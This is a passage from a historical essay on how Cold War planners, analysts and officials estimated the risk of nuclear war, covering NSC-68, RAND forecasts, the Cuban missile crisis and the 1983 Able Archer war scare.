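Planners sometimes estimated when the danger would be greatest instead of how likely war was. NSC-68, a secret policy paper that State and Defense Department officials completed for President Truman in April 1950, argued for a large military build-up. It estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954, enough to seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack. People came to call 1954 the "year of maximum danger".

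NSC-68 forecast what the Soviet Union would be able to do by 1954, which made that year a deadline for American rearmament. It gave no odds that Soviet leaders would attack once they could, so the peace of 1954 doesn't count against it. That peace could even have been credited to the build-up NSC-68 recommended. Historians can check how many bombs the Soviet Union had, but that number doesn't show how likely war was.

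Another American planning paper, *Estimate of the Effects of Nuclear Attack on This Country*, used 1959 in the same way. It judged an attack unlikely until the Soviet Union had "nuclear plenty", and described its choice of 1959 for that moment as arbitrary. It also assumed that any attack would be an attempted knockout blow. These assumptions made it possible to estimate what a nuclear attack would do to the population and to organised society, and the likelihood of an attack hardly mattered for that purpose.

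By 1965 some government advisers thought that planners had prepared too much for a massive surprise attack on American forces and most large cities. In *Changing Prospects, Missions and Roles for Civil Defense*, a report for the Office of Civil Defense from the Hudson Institute, a policy research group, Brown, Gastil and colleagues (1965) called such an attack "extremely unlikely". They expected the United States to have at least 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 500 Polaris missiles in submarines from about 1967. These would be so hard to destroy that a Soviet commander who fired at them would use up more missiles than he eliminated. They also thought Soviet leaders were habitually cautious when the risks were large, and unlikely to start a dangerous venture without a way to retreat.

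Brown and colleagues recommended planning instead for an intense crisis that gave hours, days or weeks of warning before limited strikes on American allies or the United States itself. They chose this scenario partly because they thought it the least unlikely kind of attack, and partly because it was the easiest and cheapest to prepare for. So even this scenario was not purely their best guess about how a war would begin.

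The Hudson report's ranking of the dangers resembles that of the RAND panel, which attributed 7% of the risk to surprise attack and 82% to various kinds of escalation. The agreement is some evidence for the ranking, but it would be stronger if the two groups had been more independent. Herman Kahn, who co-wrote the Hudson report, had worked at RAND until 1961, and both groups were Americans judging Soviet intentions from the outside. Brown and colleagues conceded that the Soviet leaders might change, and that those leaders might not have recognised how large the risk was in Cuba.

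### Intelligence judgments in words

Intelligence agencies usually put their judgments into words, which makes them difficult to compare with these figures. In March 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-aligned neighbours that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later wrote in his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official had asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording, they gave answers from 20% to 80%.

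No attack came, so the Brier score for the judgment is 0.04 if "a serious possibility" meant 20%, which would make it a rather good forecast, and 0.64 if it meant 80%, which would make it a bad one. The judgment was also about a conventional invasion of one country, which could have happened without nuclear war. Anyone who adds Cold War intelligence estimates to a list of nuclear probabilities has to supply both the number and the link to nuclear weapons, since the analysts may have given neither.

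### Forecasts and warnings

In December 1960 C. P. Snow, an English novelist who had trained as a physicist, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that it was a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. He reasoned that if enough states made enough weapons, some would explode through accident, folly or madness. His prediction therefore covered much more than a war between the superpowers.

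Snow's prediction applied only if there was no agreement to restrict nuclear weapons and the arms race continued. He admitted that an agreement carried its own risks, but argued that a sane person would choose a risk over a certain disaster. Someone who gives a conditional warning like this hopes that people will listen and prevent the disaster. If they do, scoring the warning as an unconditional forecast can wrongly count it as an error.

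A failed warning can be excused in this way only if its condition did not hold. The fairer reading is that Snow's condition mostly held. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and in 1968 they signed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Snow could have pointed to these as the beginning of the agreement he wanted. But his argument depended on the number of weapons and of states that had them, and both grew during the decade as the arms race continued and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. No nuclear weapon went off in war or by accident, so Snow was wrong to speak of certainty. A forecast of 30% would have been consistent with that outcome.

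The RAND panel's numbers are closer to plain forecasts, but they also involve assumptions about policy. The questionnaire asked for the probability of war. When Gordon and Helmer compared the January answers with the effect of the 42 measures, they labelled those answers "status quo", as if every member had assumed policy would not change. But a member who expected governments to adopt some of the measures anyway would already have given a lower number. The exercise still had an advantage over Snow's speech, because the panel estimated the risk both with and without the action it recommended.

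One of the panellists objected that such predictions might defeat themselves, since announcing a high risk could prompt people to reduce it. Gordon and Helmer doubted that their own study would change history. They accepted, however, that a respondent might shade an answer in order to influence events. They denied only that honest forecasting is logically impossible in such a case. Let f(x) be the probability of war once someone has announced a probability of x. If a higher announcement makes governments more careful, f(x) falls as x rises, and at one point the two are equal:

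f(x) = x

Suppose the risk would be 30% if a forecaster announced zero, and each percentage point announced lowers it by half a point. Announcing 30% would cut the risk to 15%, so the forecast would be too high. Announcing 20% would leave the risk at exactly 20%, so an honest forecaster would announce that. The proof doesn't help a reader who has only the published number tell whether the person behind it was forecasting or campaigning. The speaker's purpose and any "unless" in the original text are better guides to that.

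### Which figures the peace contradicts

The annual figures can be tested in the same way as the constant rates in the earlier table of 77 years without nuclear use. Here the test applies each figure only from the date of the estimate to the end of 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved, because people who estimated the risk of a Cold War conflict weren't necessarily making claims about later decades. All the figures except the panel's come from ajj.

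| Estimate | Annual risk | Years to the end of 1991 | Chance of no war if the rate was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirshleifer, 1953 | 10% | 38 | 2% |
| RAND consensus, early 1960s | 1% | about 30 | 74% |
| Gordon and Helmer's panel, January 1964 (25-year median) | 0.9% | 28 | 78% |
| Joint Chiefs, 1970 (median) | 0.5% | 21 | 90% |
| Office of Civil Defense, 1970 (median) | 1% | 21 | 81% |
| Office of Civil Defense, 1970 (mean) | 2% | 21 | 65% |
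| FEMA, 1983 | 0.1% or less | 8 | 99% or more |

Only Hirshleifer's figure is hard to reconcile with the peace that followed, and only if it is read as a rate that lasted for decades. At 10% a year, the chance of getting through the first five years without a war was still 59%, and it takes 29 peaceful years for the chance to fall below the conventional 5% threshold. If he was describing the early 1950s, when American and Chinese troops were fighting in Korea and nobody knew how the nuclear rivalry would develop, the later peace is very weak evidence about whether he was right.

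The peace is compatible with all the other rates and barely helps to choose between them. It was only about 1.4 times as likely under the Joint Chiefs' median as under the Office of Civil Defense's mean, although the Office's rate is four times as high. FEMA's figure is almost untested, because eight years without a war would have been the expected result at any rate in the table except Hirshleifer's.

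Whether the war forecast by the RAND panel happened depends on what "major war" meant. From 1965 the United States sent large forces into Vietnam, where the war went on to kill more than a million people. A small war had become much more violent, which was the second most likely route to major war on the panel's list. Anyone who counted a war of that size as "major" would have to say that the event happened within two years of the forecast. Gordon and Helmer took the term to mean a third world war, which never happened, and the panel had given an 80% chance that there would be no such war over 25 years.

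The study's other panels made forecasts that are easier to check. They correctly expected organ transplants and a global system of communication satellites. They also expected a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, neither of which happened, and a world population of 4.3 billion in that year, about half a billion too low. These mistakes don't show that the war panel was wrong, because its members were different people answering different questions. But when four of the other panels, including the space panel, answered their questions again, the range that held the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its former width. Agreement among Delphi panellists therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence of accuracy.

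## The Cuban missile crisis and the evidence that came later

Planners who estimated the annual risk of war rarely stated the beliefs behind their figures. But for the Cuban missile crisis, historians know many of those beliefs and can compare them with Soviet records of what was on the island and what Moscow had ordered.

### Four recollections of the danger

In his 1965 biography of Kennedy, the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen reported that Kennedy said after the crisis that the odds of the Soviet Union going to war had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) presents this figure alongside statements by three of Kennedy's advisers: Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, National Security Adviser Bundy, and Treasury Secretary Dillon.

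| Person | Judgment | First published | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | Between one in three and even | 1965, by Sorensen | War with the Soviet Union |
| McNamara | Feared he might not live to see another Saturday night | 1986 | His own death, presumably in a nuclear war |
| Bundy | 1 in 100 | 1988 | Escalation to nuclear weapons |
| Dillon | No "real risk" | 1989 | A nuclear exchange |

All four are later recollections, and the peaceful ending may have changed how participants remembered the danger. Hellman also warns that participants sometimes had a motive to play down the danger and sometimes to exaggerate it. In the early 1980s, for instance, McNamara and Bundy publicly criticised what they saw as President Reagan's brinkmanship, according to the National Security Archive. That gave both men a reason to stress how frightening the crisis had been, yet Bundy still put the danger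 at 1 in 100.

Later writers have made it unclear where Kennedy's figure came from. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, an article in Foreign Affairs by the political scientist Graham Allison, presents it as what Kennedy thought during the standoff. The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same range to historians judging in hindsight. Someone who collected both versions and the original could easily count a single remark three times, as a president's recollection, an estimate made during the crisis and a scholarly consensus.

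Kennedy estimated the odds of war and Bundy the odds of nuclear war, so both could be right if a war over Cuba had only a 2% or 3% chance of becoming nuclear. An American official could have believed that in 1962, but it is much harder to believe now that we know what Soviet forces had on the island.

Hellman takes the archives into account in his estimate. He puts the risk that a crisis like this one would end in full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%, because he thinks humanity would have little chance of surviving ten of them. At exactly 10% per crisis, the chance of surviving ten would be 35%, which is not small. At 20% it would be 11%, so his reasoning seems to imply a risk well above 10%. He also uses the crisis to support his estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war.

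### What Washington got wrong

On 19 September 1962 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that judged a Soviet deployment of strategic missiles in Cuba unlikely. Such a deployment would have departed from Soviet policy, and the analysts saw no sign of one. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) notes that the first missiles had landed ten days earlier. The Soviet Union had also broken the supposed pattern before, when it stationed medium-range missiles in East Germany for six months in 1959. CIA analysts had worked this out by January 1961, but the people who wrote the September estimate had not seen their report. The CIA's director of analysis at the time was Sherman Kent, who in 1951 had found that his colleagues disagreed widely about what "a serious possibility" meant.

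The bad forecast in September is mainly evidence about how far officials could trust their picture of Soviet behaviour. They had reasoned from precedent, which is usually sensible, but they had the precedent wrong. The forecast doesn't show that Kennedy later set the odds of war too low, because he learned of the missiles on 16 October and could allow for them.

Other mistakes lasted through the whole crisis. American intelligence estimated that there were roughly 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were almost 43,000. An invasion would therefore have killed far more Soviet soldiers than Washington expected, and made it harder for Moscow to accept defeat. But the Americans overestimated the Soviet long-range missile force, so Khrushchev had even more reason to avoid a nuclear war than they realised. According to Bernstein, in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years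 Later*, they thought the Soviet Union had about 75 intercontinental missiles, when the true number was probably between 20 and 44.

Kennedy knew about some of the most alarming events at the time. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane from Alaska strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went to escort it home. The Soviet fighters could not reach the U-2 because it flew at 70,000 feet and they could climb only to about 60,000. The same day a Soviet missile crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy heard about both planes within hours, so whatever odds he had in mind afterwards already reflected them, although he didn't know that the crew in Cuba had acted against Khrushchev's orders.

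Fidel Castro's letter to Khrushchev, by contrast, was unknown in Washington. On the night of 26 October, Castro, convinced that an American invasion was about to begin, went to the Soviet embassy and dictated a message to the ambassador. It urged the Soviet Union to launch a full nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded. People often describe the letter as a call for a first strike, which is fair, but the call was conditional on an invasion. The message seems to have made Khrushchev more cautious. He later told the ambassador that it had helped push him into accepting Kennedy's terms. By Morgan's timings, he must have meant the ambassador's advance summary, which reached Moscow on the afternoon of 27 October, because the full letter arrived at one o'clock the next day, after the Soviet leadership had met that morning to accept the deal.

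### Nuclear weapons for use on the island

The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft. Morgan counts 104 because he includes six for coastal defence missiles. American planners assumed that warheads for the strategic missiles were in Cuba but discounted the possibility of tactical ones. Reconnaissance photographs showed the Lunas, which could carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and the planners mistook the cruise missiles for a conventional model. Three of those cruise missiles, each with a warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, stood ready near the American naval base at Guantánamo.

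It is uncertain whether Soviet commanders would have used their tactical nuclear weapons against an American invasion. Anatoly Gribkov, the general who revealed the weapons at Havana in 1992, had helped to plan the deployment, and he said the commanders were authorised to use them if the Americans landed. He produced a draft order from September 1962, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, had never signed it. Gribkov and other veterans maintained that Malinovsky gave the permission orally before the commanders left for Cuba.

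Malinovsky's telegrams during the crisis are better evidence of what Moscow wanted. On 22 October he told General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces except the strategic missiles and the nuclear warheads. On 27 October Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed a ban on firing nuclear weapons from missiles, Lunas or aircraft without orders from Moscow. The National Security Archive reads the second telegram as a sign that Soviet leaders feared their officers would otherwise use the weapons. That is plausible, but Malinovsky presented the ban as already in force, which is equally consistent with Soviet leaders never having meant to let officers in Cuba decide.

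A written ban could not physically prevent a launch. The cruise missile warheads had no locks, and Morgan writes that a lieutenant and a few technicians could have launched a missile. Khrushchev had also forbidden his forces to shoot down U-2s, but they shot one down. Pliyev's deputy gave permission while Pliyev was away from headquarters, and nobody was punished. Morgan expects that officers under American air attack would have made many such decisions, and thinks it quite likely that a few would have involved nuclear weapons.

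The National Security Archive goes further and concludes that Soviet forces would in all likelihood have fired tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo against a landing. That is too confident, because shooting at a spy plane with an ordinary missile is a much smaller step than starting a nuclear war. General Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, wrote that only tactical nuclear weapons could have repelled a massive assault. But he also warned, in recollections the Archive published for the sixtieth anniversary, that "only madmen could unleash a war" with them. Even so, few people who have seen this evidence would put the chance of nuclear use during an invasion as low as 2% or 3%.

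### What happened aboard B-59

The Soviet Union had also sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each carrying 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. American ships tracked them and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of the signals, but nobody passed it on to the submarines. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Vasily Arkhipov recalled temperatures of 50°C aboard, too little drinking water and sailors who fainted at their posts. He was chief of staff of the submarine brigade and was travelling on B-59, which had to surface on the night of 27 October because its batteries were exhausted.

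The best-known account of what happened, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), comes from Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio interception team. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper while the submarine was still submerged. He ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". In Orlov's telling, Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

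Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, told a different story to the National Security Archive in 2012. In his account, the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. Searchlights blinded Savitsky and aircraft were firing close by. He thought war had begun, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow way down. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back. Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

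Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov did, and he never mentioned an order to fire a nuclear weapon. He said that Savitsky was too dazzled to give any orders, and that by the time he could see again, the aircraft was clearly firing past them. He also said that a captain in Savitsky's position might have dived by instinct after the first shots, and that once under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at the submarine.

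Arkhipov's silence about the order is weak evidence that it was never given, because he was defending the navy's reputation. He opened his talk by denouncing the newspaper that had broken the story, which he considered part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 also leaves the incident out, but they had good reason to hide it from their superiors. The accounts best support the conclusion that a captain with a nuclear torpedo came under what looked like an attack while he had no reliable contact with Moscow. They don't establish how close he came to firing. Morgan accepts the version set on the conning tower and concludes that B-59 was "not quite as close" to firing as people used to think.

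Kennedy worried about submarines during the crisis. Arkhipov quotes Robert Kennedy's memoir, in which the president asks whether there is some way to avoid a first clash with a Soviet submarine, "almost anything but that". The president may therefore have allowed for a clash at sea when he estimated the odds of war, though he did not know that the first shot might be nuclear.

### Reasons to think war was less likely

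The records also contain good news that Washington lacked at the time. By 25 October, three days before the public settlement, the Soviet leadership was deciding to withdraw the strategic missiles. Ships carrying more of them turned round that day to avoid challenging the American blockade. So Washington's most frightening weekend came after Moscow had begun to retreat. The retreat was only partial, because Moscow meant to keep its tactical warheads in Cuba, and Soviet troops were still unloading them on the nights of 26 to 28 October. On 28 October Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to ground his fighters and not to use his anti-aircraft missiles, to avoid clashes with American planes.

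Kennedy was far more willing to compromise than the public knew. On 27 October, he made the secret offer to remove 15 Jupiter missiles from Turkey through his brother Robert. Most of his advisers had opposed including the Jupiters in the formal reply, and only about half of them learned of the offer. The Americans involved kept the secret for about 25 years, and early memoirs by Kennedy's aides described a president who had refused any such trade. If the private offer failed, Kennedy planned to have the United Nations propose the exchange as if the idea were its own, and he would then accept it publicly.

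How much this lowers the risk depends on what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused. Morgan believes Kennedy would have ordered air strikes and an invasion, which he had told his commanders to be ready to carry out by 29 or 30 October. Sheldon Stern, a historian who has listened to hundreds of hours of Kennedy's recordings, thinks Kennedy would have pursued the public trade first. Kennedy never had to choose, so no document can settle the question.

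### Splitting the risk into three parts

To see what each discovery changes, we can split the risk of a full nuclear exchange into three probabilities: that the United States invades Cuba, that someone uses a nuclear weapon if it does, and that this use grows into a full exchange. Multiplying them gives the risk of a full exchange through an invasion. The numbers in the table are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them as actual estimates. The first row is the estimate an official might make without knowing about the tactical weapons.

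| New information | Invasion | Nuclear use, if invasion | Full exchange, if use | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (October 1962) | 30% | 5% | 30% | 0.45% |
| 98 tactical warheads in Cuba | 30% | **40%** | 30% | 3.6% |
| Moscow's ban on local use | 30% | **25%** | 30% | 2.25% |
| The Turkish trade and Khrushchev's early retreat | **10%** | 25% | 30% | 0.75% |
| Cruise missiles near Guantánamo and 43,000 Soviet troops | 10% | 25% | **50%** | 1.25% |

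The tactical warheads multiply the risk by eight, but most of that increase then disappears, leaving a final figure nearly three times the first. That figure depends heavily on the chance of an invasion. A reader who agrees with Morgan about Kennedy's intentions might leave that chance at 30% and get an overall risk of 3.75%. Someone who thinks Kennedy would almost never have invaded might put it at 1% and get 0.125%, well below the official's original estimate, even while accepting everything historians have found about the warheads.

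B-59 needs a separate estimate from the table, because a nuclear torpedo could have started a war without an invasion. If there was a 1% chance of a nuclear torpedo being fired, and half of such cases would have led to a full exchange, this adds about half a percentage point to the total. The stray U-2 would also need a separate estimate.

The three parts can also affect each other. Had Washington known about the tactical warheads, it would probably have been less willing to invade. Because Khrushchev kept them secret, they could not deter an invasion, and invading troops would have been unprepared for them. The American officials' ignorance therefore contributed to the danger as well as making their estimates less accurate.

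### Control and luck

Some critics think the search for close calls misses the point. Theodore Voorhees argues in *The Silent Guns of Two Octobers* that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev ever intended to fight, and that both were powerful enough at home to prevent a war. Each could overrule his advisers and disregard his allies, and each kept personal control of the main decisions, which is how they ended the crisis so quickly once they chose to. On this view, the U-2 shot down over Cuba supports the case for control. An officer disobeyed, but Khrushchev was furious, Kennedy decided not to retaliate, and the crisis ended the next day. Voorhees suggests that fear of nuclear weapons virtually guaranteed a settlement.

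Stern, who helped Voorhees find a publisher, reviewed the book for History News Network (2020). He agrees that Kennedy would never have chosen nuclear war, but doubts that anyone could direct such a large operation from Moscow, more than 6,000 miles away. The Soviet embassy in Washington had no direct line to the Kremlin, so it sent coded messages by commercial telegram, which could take 8 to 12 hours, and relied on bicycle couriers who sometimes stopped on the way. In Cuba, at least one base commander moved nuclear warheads to his missile site without Moscow's permission. Bernstein adds American examples that Kennedy and his senior advisers did not control, including a test launch of an intercontinental missile from California that Soviet observers might have taken for the start of an attack.

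Stern finds it all but inconceivable that a hundred repetitions of the crisis would bear out Voorhees's confidence in a peaceful end. That is a good answer to someone who thinks peace was inevitable, but it doesn't show that the risk of war was high. Even if each repetition carried only a 3% risk of war, the chance that all hundred would end peacefully is less than 5%. Stern could therefore be right even if Kennedy's odds of war were ten times too high.

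In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that people were lucky in a nuclear crisis when they escaped disaster for reasons unrelated to their efforts at control, or because those efforts failed. The signalling officer who blocked Savitsky's way is an example, if Ketov's story is right, because no procedure had put him there to prevent a nuclear war. Pelopidas thinks scholars and officials often mention luck but then draw lessons about crisis management as though it had played no part, which makes them overconfident that leaders can manage the next crisis too. McNamara came to a similar view and concluded that governments must avoid such crises because they cannot manage them.

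Voorhees and Pelopidas are partly answering different questions. Voorhees has a strong case that the two leaders wanted to settle, which lowers the chance of a deliberate war but does much less to lower the chance that a submarine captain or an artillery officer would start one. Still, the fact that luck played a part doesn't establish how much of it was needed. On the conning tower of B-59, for example, Arkhipov might have called Savitsky back even if the way down had been clear.

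### Did officials underrate the danger?

Allison argues that what people have learned since 1962 "has done nothing to lengthen those odds", meaning Kennedy's odds of war. His main evidence is the tactical nuclear weapons, but these would mostly have affected what happened after an American attack. They therefore raise the chance that a war would have become nuclear much more than the chance of a war. Khrushchev's early retreat makes war look less likely. So does Kennedy's readiness to trade, at least for anyone who had believed the early memoirs, though Kennedy himself already knew what he was prepared to offer.

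The officials who most clearly underrated the danger were those who pressed for an invasion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended one without considering that the landing force might meet nuclear weapons. Morgan thinks they could have foreseen that possibility. On 26 October, John McCone, the director of the CIA, showed Kennedy a photograph of a Luna and pointed out that it could carry a nuclear warhead, but nobody followed this up. A careful adviser had enough evidence to raise the estimate. Dillon's confidence is hard to defend for the same reason. The evidence doesn't show whether Kennedy underrated the danger overall. His odds of war may well have been too high, but a war was more likely to become nuclear than he knew.

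A stronger criticism is that the officials knew too little for their numbers to mean much. In the illustrative table, a single discovery changes the risk eightfold, so officials who did not know what was in Cuba could not have estimated the nuclear risk more precisely than that. Their reasoning also had gaps they could have noticed without the evidence that came later. Bernstein, who studied the records of Kennedy's advisory group, found that nobody in it dwelt on the likelihood of a catastrophic error, such as an unauthorised launch. An estimate that leaves out accidents and disobedience will usually be too low, even if every fact behind it is correct.

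The estimates can still be useful. Kennedy had to decide whether to give up 15 obsolete missiles in Turkey to end the crisis sooner. The Harvard Gazette reports an estimate of 100 million deaths if war had come. If even Bundy's 1 in 100 is taken as the chance of nuclear war, the average toll would be a million deaths, and a tenth of that chance would mean 100,000. The trade was worth making at any of these odds, so Kennedy did not need an accurate number to choose well.

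## The 1983 war scare and how judgments of it changed

The Cuban archives mostly corrected mistakes about weapons, troops and orders. The argument over November 1983 is about what Soviet leaders believed, which is harder to establish from documents. Some historians think those leaders mistook a NATO exercise for the start of a real attack, and others think they hardly noticed it. Judgments have changed several times, either because new documents appeared or because people reinterpreted old ones.

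People who argue about the episode often treat three questions as one: whether Soviet leaders feared an attack, whether their forces prepared for one, and whether war was likely. The answers can differ, because a government can put aircraft on alert as a signal without expecting an attack, and frightened leaders can still decide to wait.

### A tense year and a NATO exercise

In 1983 the United States was about to put Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe to counter Soviet SS-20 missiles. That January the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told a West German politician that a Pershing II could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for a missile launched from America. During an American naval exercise that spring, aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on a Pacific island. The National Security Archive describes both the conversation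 and the exercise. In September the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which made relations worse, and in October American troops invaded Grenada.

Andropov had worried about a surprise attack since at least 1981, when he was head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. He told its officers that their main task was to detect Western preparations for a nuclear strike, and the programme for doing this became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 KGB stations abroad received a list of 20 tasks, which included finding out how much blood was in blood banks and what church leaders were doing. Headquarters warned them that an attack might be disguised as a military exercise.

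Able Archer 83 was the last in a series of NATO exercises called Autumn Forge. Headquarters staff practised getting permission to use nuclear weapons and passing on the orders. In the exercise's scenario, as the historian Simon Miles describes it in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO struck East European cities with nuclear weapons and then launched an all-out attack.

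NATO held Able Archer every year, but the National Security Archive counts at least four new components in the 1983 exercise. A British report of March 1984 mentioned new message formats for the move to nuclear war, and messages that took forces through each stage of alert on paper. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) adds an airlift of 19,000 soldiers, but that happened earlier in Autumn Forge, the series of exercises that included Able Archer. President Reagan and the Joint Chiefs stayed out of Able Archer to show that it was only a rehearsal.

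### The estimate of May 1984

Six months later, American intelligence agencies made their first formal joint judgment of whether Soviet leaders feared an attack. *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984), issued by the Director of Central Intelligence, stated that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". It gave a "very low probability" that the top leaders were seriously worried about nuclear war breaking out soon.

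The analysts pointed out that Soviet forces as a whole had not gone on alert and that Soviet diplomats did not sound frightened. They conceded that the reaction to Able Archer had been "somewhat greater than usual", but they inferred that Moscow had not expected an attack because only some air units had raised their readiness.

The analysts also admitted that they had too little information about the Soviet leaders' mood, how those leaders made decisions, and how they interpreted American exercises. Nobody had yet compared in detail what the two sides' forces were doing at the same time. Given these gaps, the analysts could reasonably have said that the leaders were probably not afraid, but calling the chance "very low" was too confident.

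Some American officials disagreed at the time. The CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report* describes a meeting at which participants compared the Soviet talk of war to earlier campaigns Moscow had used for effect, and one person strongly objected. In June 1984 the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a list of warning signs that had built up over a longer period. Casey argued that some of them, such as the Soviet army no longer helping with the harvest, required too much sacrifice to be mere propaganda. He was mostly reinterpreting information the agencies already had. Reagan called the list "really scary", but in August a second estimate repeated the May conclusion in almost the same words.

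### From a defector's account to the 1990 report

New evidence came in 1985, when Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had been spying for Britain, escaped from the Soviet Union. He gave a detailed account of RYaN and provided documents from KGB headquarters. In 1987 American intelligence learned more about a KGB computer model meant to show when the Soviet Union had become weak enough to invite an attack.

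The agencies were inconsistent in accepting this. In December 1987, analysts still judged that top Soviet leaders, on the whole, had not regarded a surprise attack in peacetime as a serious prospect. Two months later, in a tightly restricted annex, analysts accepted that some leaders had seen an increased threat of war. A more widely read estimate at the end of 1988 repeated the earlier doubts.

In January 1989 Leonard Perroots, a retiring general who had headed intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe during Able Archer, complained in a letter that nobody had dealt with the episode properly. The letter prompted the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. Its report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), concluded that Soviet leaders had thought an American first strike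 was becoming more likely. It added that the United States might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger".

This contradicts the 1984 estimate less than it seems to, because someone can think an attack is becoming more likely without thinking it is imminent. The 1984 analysts had also reported serious Soviet concern about the American military build-up.

The board acknowledged that part of its confidence came from information nobody had in 1984. It also read the limited Soviet alert differently from the 1984 analysts, who had treated it as a sign of calm. Some intelligence officials told the board that Moscow might have prepared quietly to avoid raising tensions. The board also found that when analysts had no information about a unit's readiness, they had assumed it was unchanged. These are good reasons to doubt that Soviet leaders were calm, but they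 don't show that the leaders were afraid.

The board's more useful criticism was that analysts should have judged both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fear had a 10% chance of being genuine, and that wrongly dismissing it would do fifty times as much harm as wrongly taking it seriously. The expected harm would be 0.1 × 50 = 5 for dismissing it and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for taking it seriously. On those numbers, Washington should have been careful not to alarm Moscow, even though the fear was probably not genuine.

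When the board's report came out in 2015, Jones and colleagues presented it as proof that the scare was real and highlighted its details of Soviet movements. Soviet aircraft had flown more than 36 intelligence missions, and helicopters had carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. All other flights had stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. These details were new to historians, but the board's judgment was 25 years old and rested largely on American and British sources. According to Miles, the board was also cautious about Able Archer itself and called the depth of Soviet concern "difficult to gauge".

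### The Perroots memorandum

The State Department published Perroots's own account in February 2021, in its *Editorial Note*, an appendix to a volume of its historical records. He described an American intelligence report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on alert on 2 November 1983. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness, which could have meant at least 108 aircraft. One squadron had trouble balancing its load, and Perroots's analysts suspected it was carrying weapons it had never loaded before. In December a second report said that an alert in another Soviet air army had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

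The memorandum gave historians new detail about what Soviet forces did, but little about why. Slate credits Perroots with interpreting the Soviet moves correctly and stopping an escalation, but his own account is more modest. He advised his commander to watch and wait because there was too little evidence to justify a higher American alert. He wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the rest of the evidence, or whether war had been "a possibility at all". CIA staff replied to him that the alert was abnormal, as he had said, but that no other Soviet strategic forces had adopted such a posture.

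After the State Department deleted these pages, the National Security Archive republished them in November 2025, along with a CIA study from the 1980s that had never been public. According to the study, the Pershing II gave Moscow another reason to strike first once it judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. The study left open how far the war scare was a real fear and how far parts of the Soviet security apparatus had created or used it for their own ends.

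### Were Soviet leaders afraid?

Miles argues that American beliefs about what Soviet leaders thought cannot show what those leaders actually thought. He published his main article on the subject in 2020 and kept this view after the Perroots release, as the title of Miles (2021), *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, shows. He relies on Soviet, East German and Czechoslovak records and on interviews with former officials, and builds on earlier work by the historian Mark Kramer.

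These records suggest that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. A month before Able Archer, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had yet to be made. The final list of 292 warning signs was not ready until 1986. This is strong evidence that no working computer system alarmed the Kremlin, but weaker evidence that officers abroad did not, because they had been collecting information since at least February 1983. Gordievsky said that they had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it.

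Gordievsky also remembered a telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. He took the telegram as evidence that Moscow feared a first strike, but nobody has found it in the archives. Kramer suggests that KGB sources passed on unfounded rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misinterpreted the reports.

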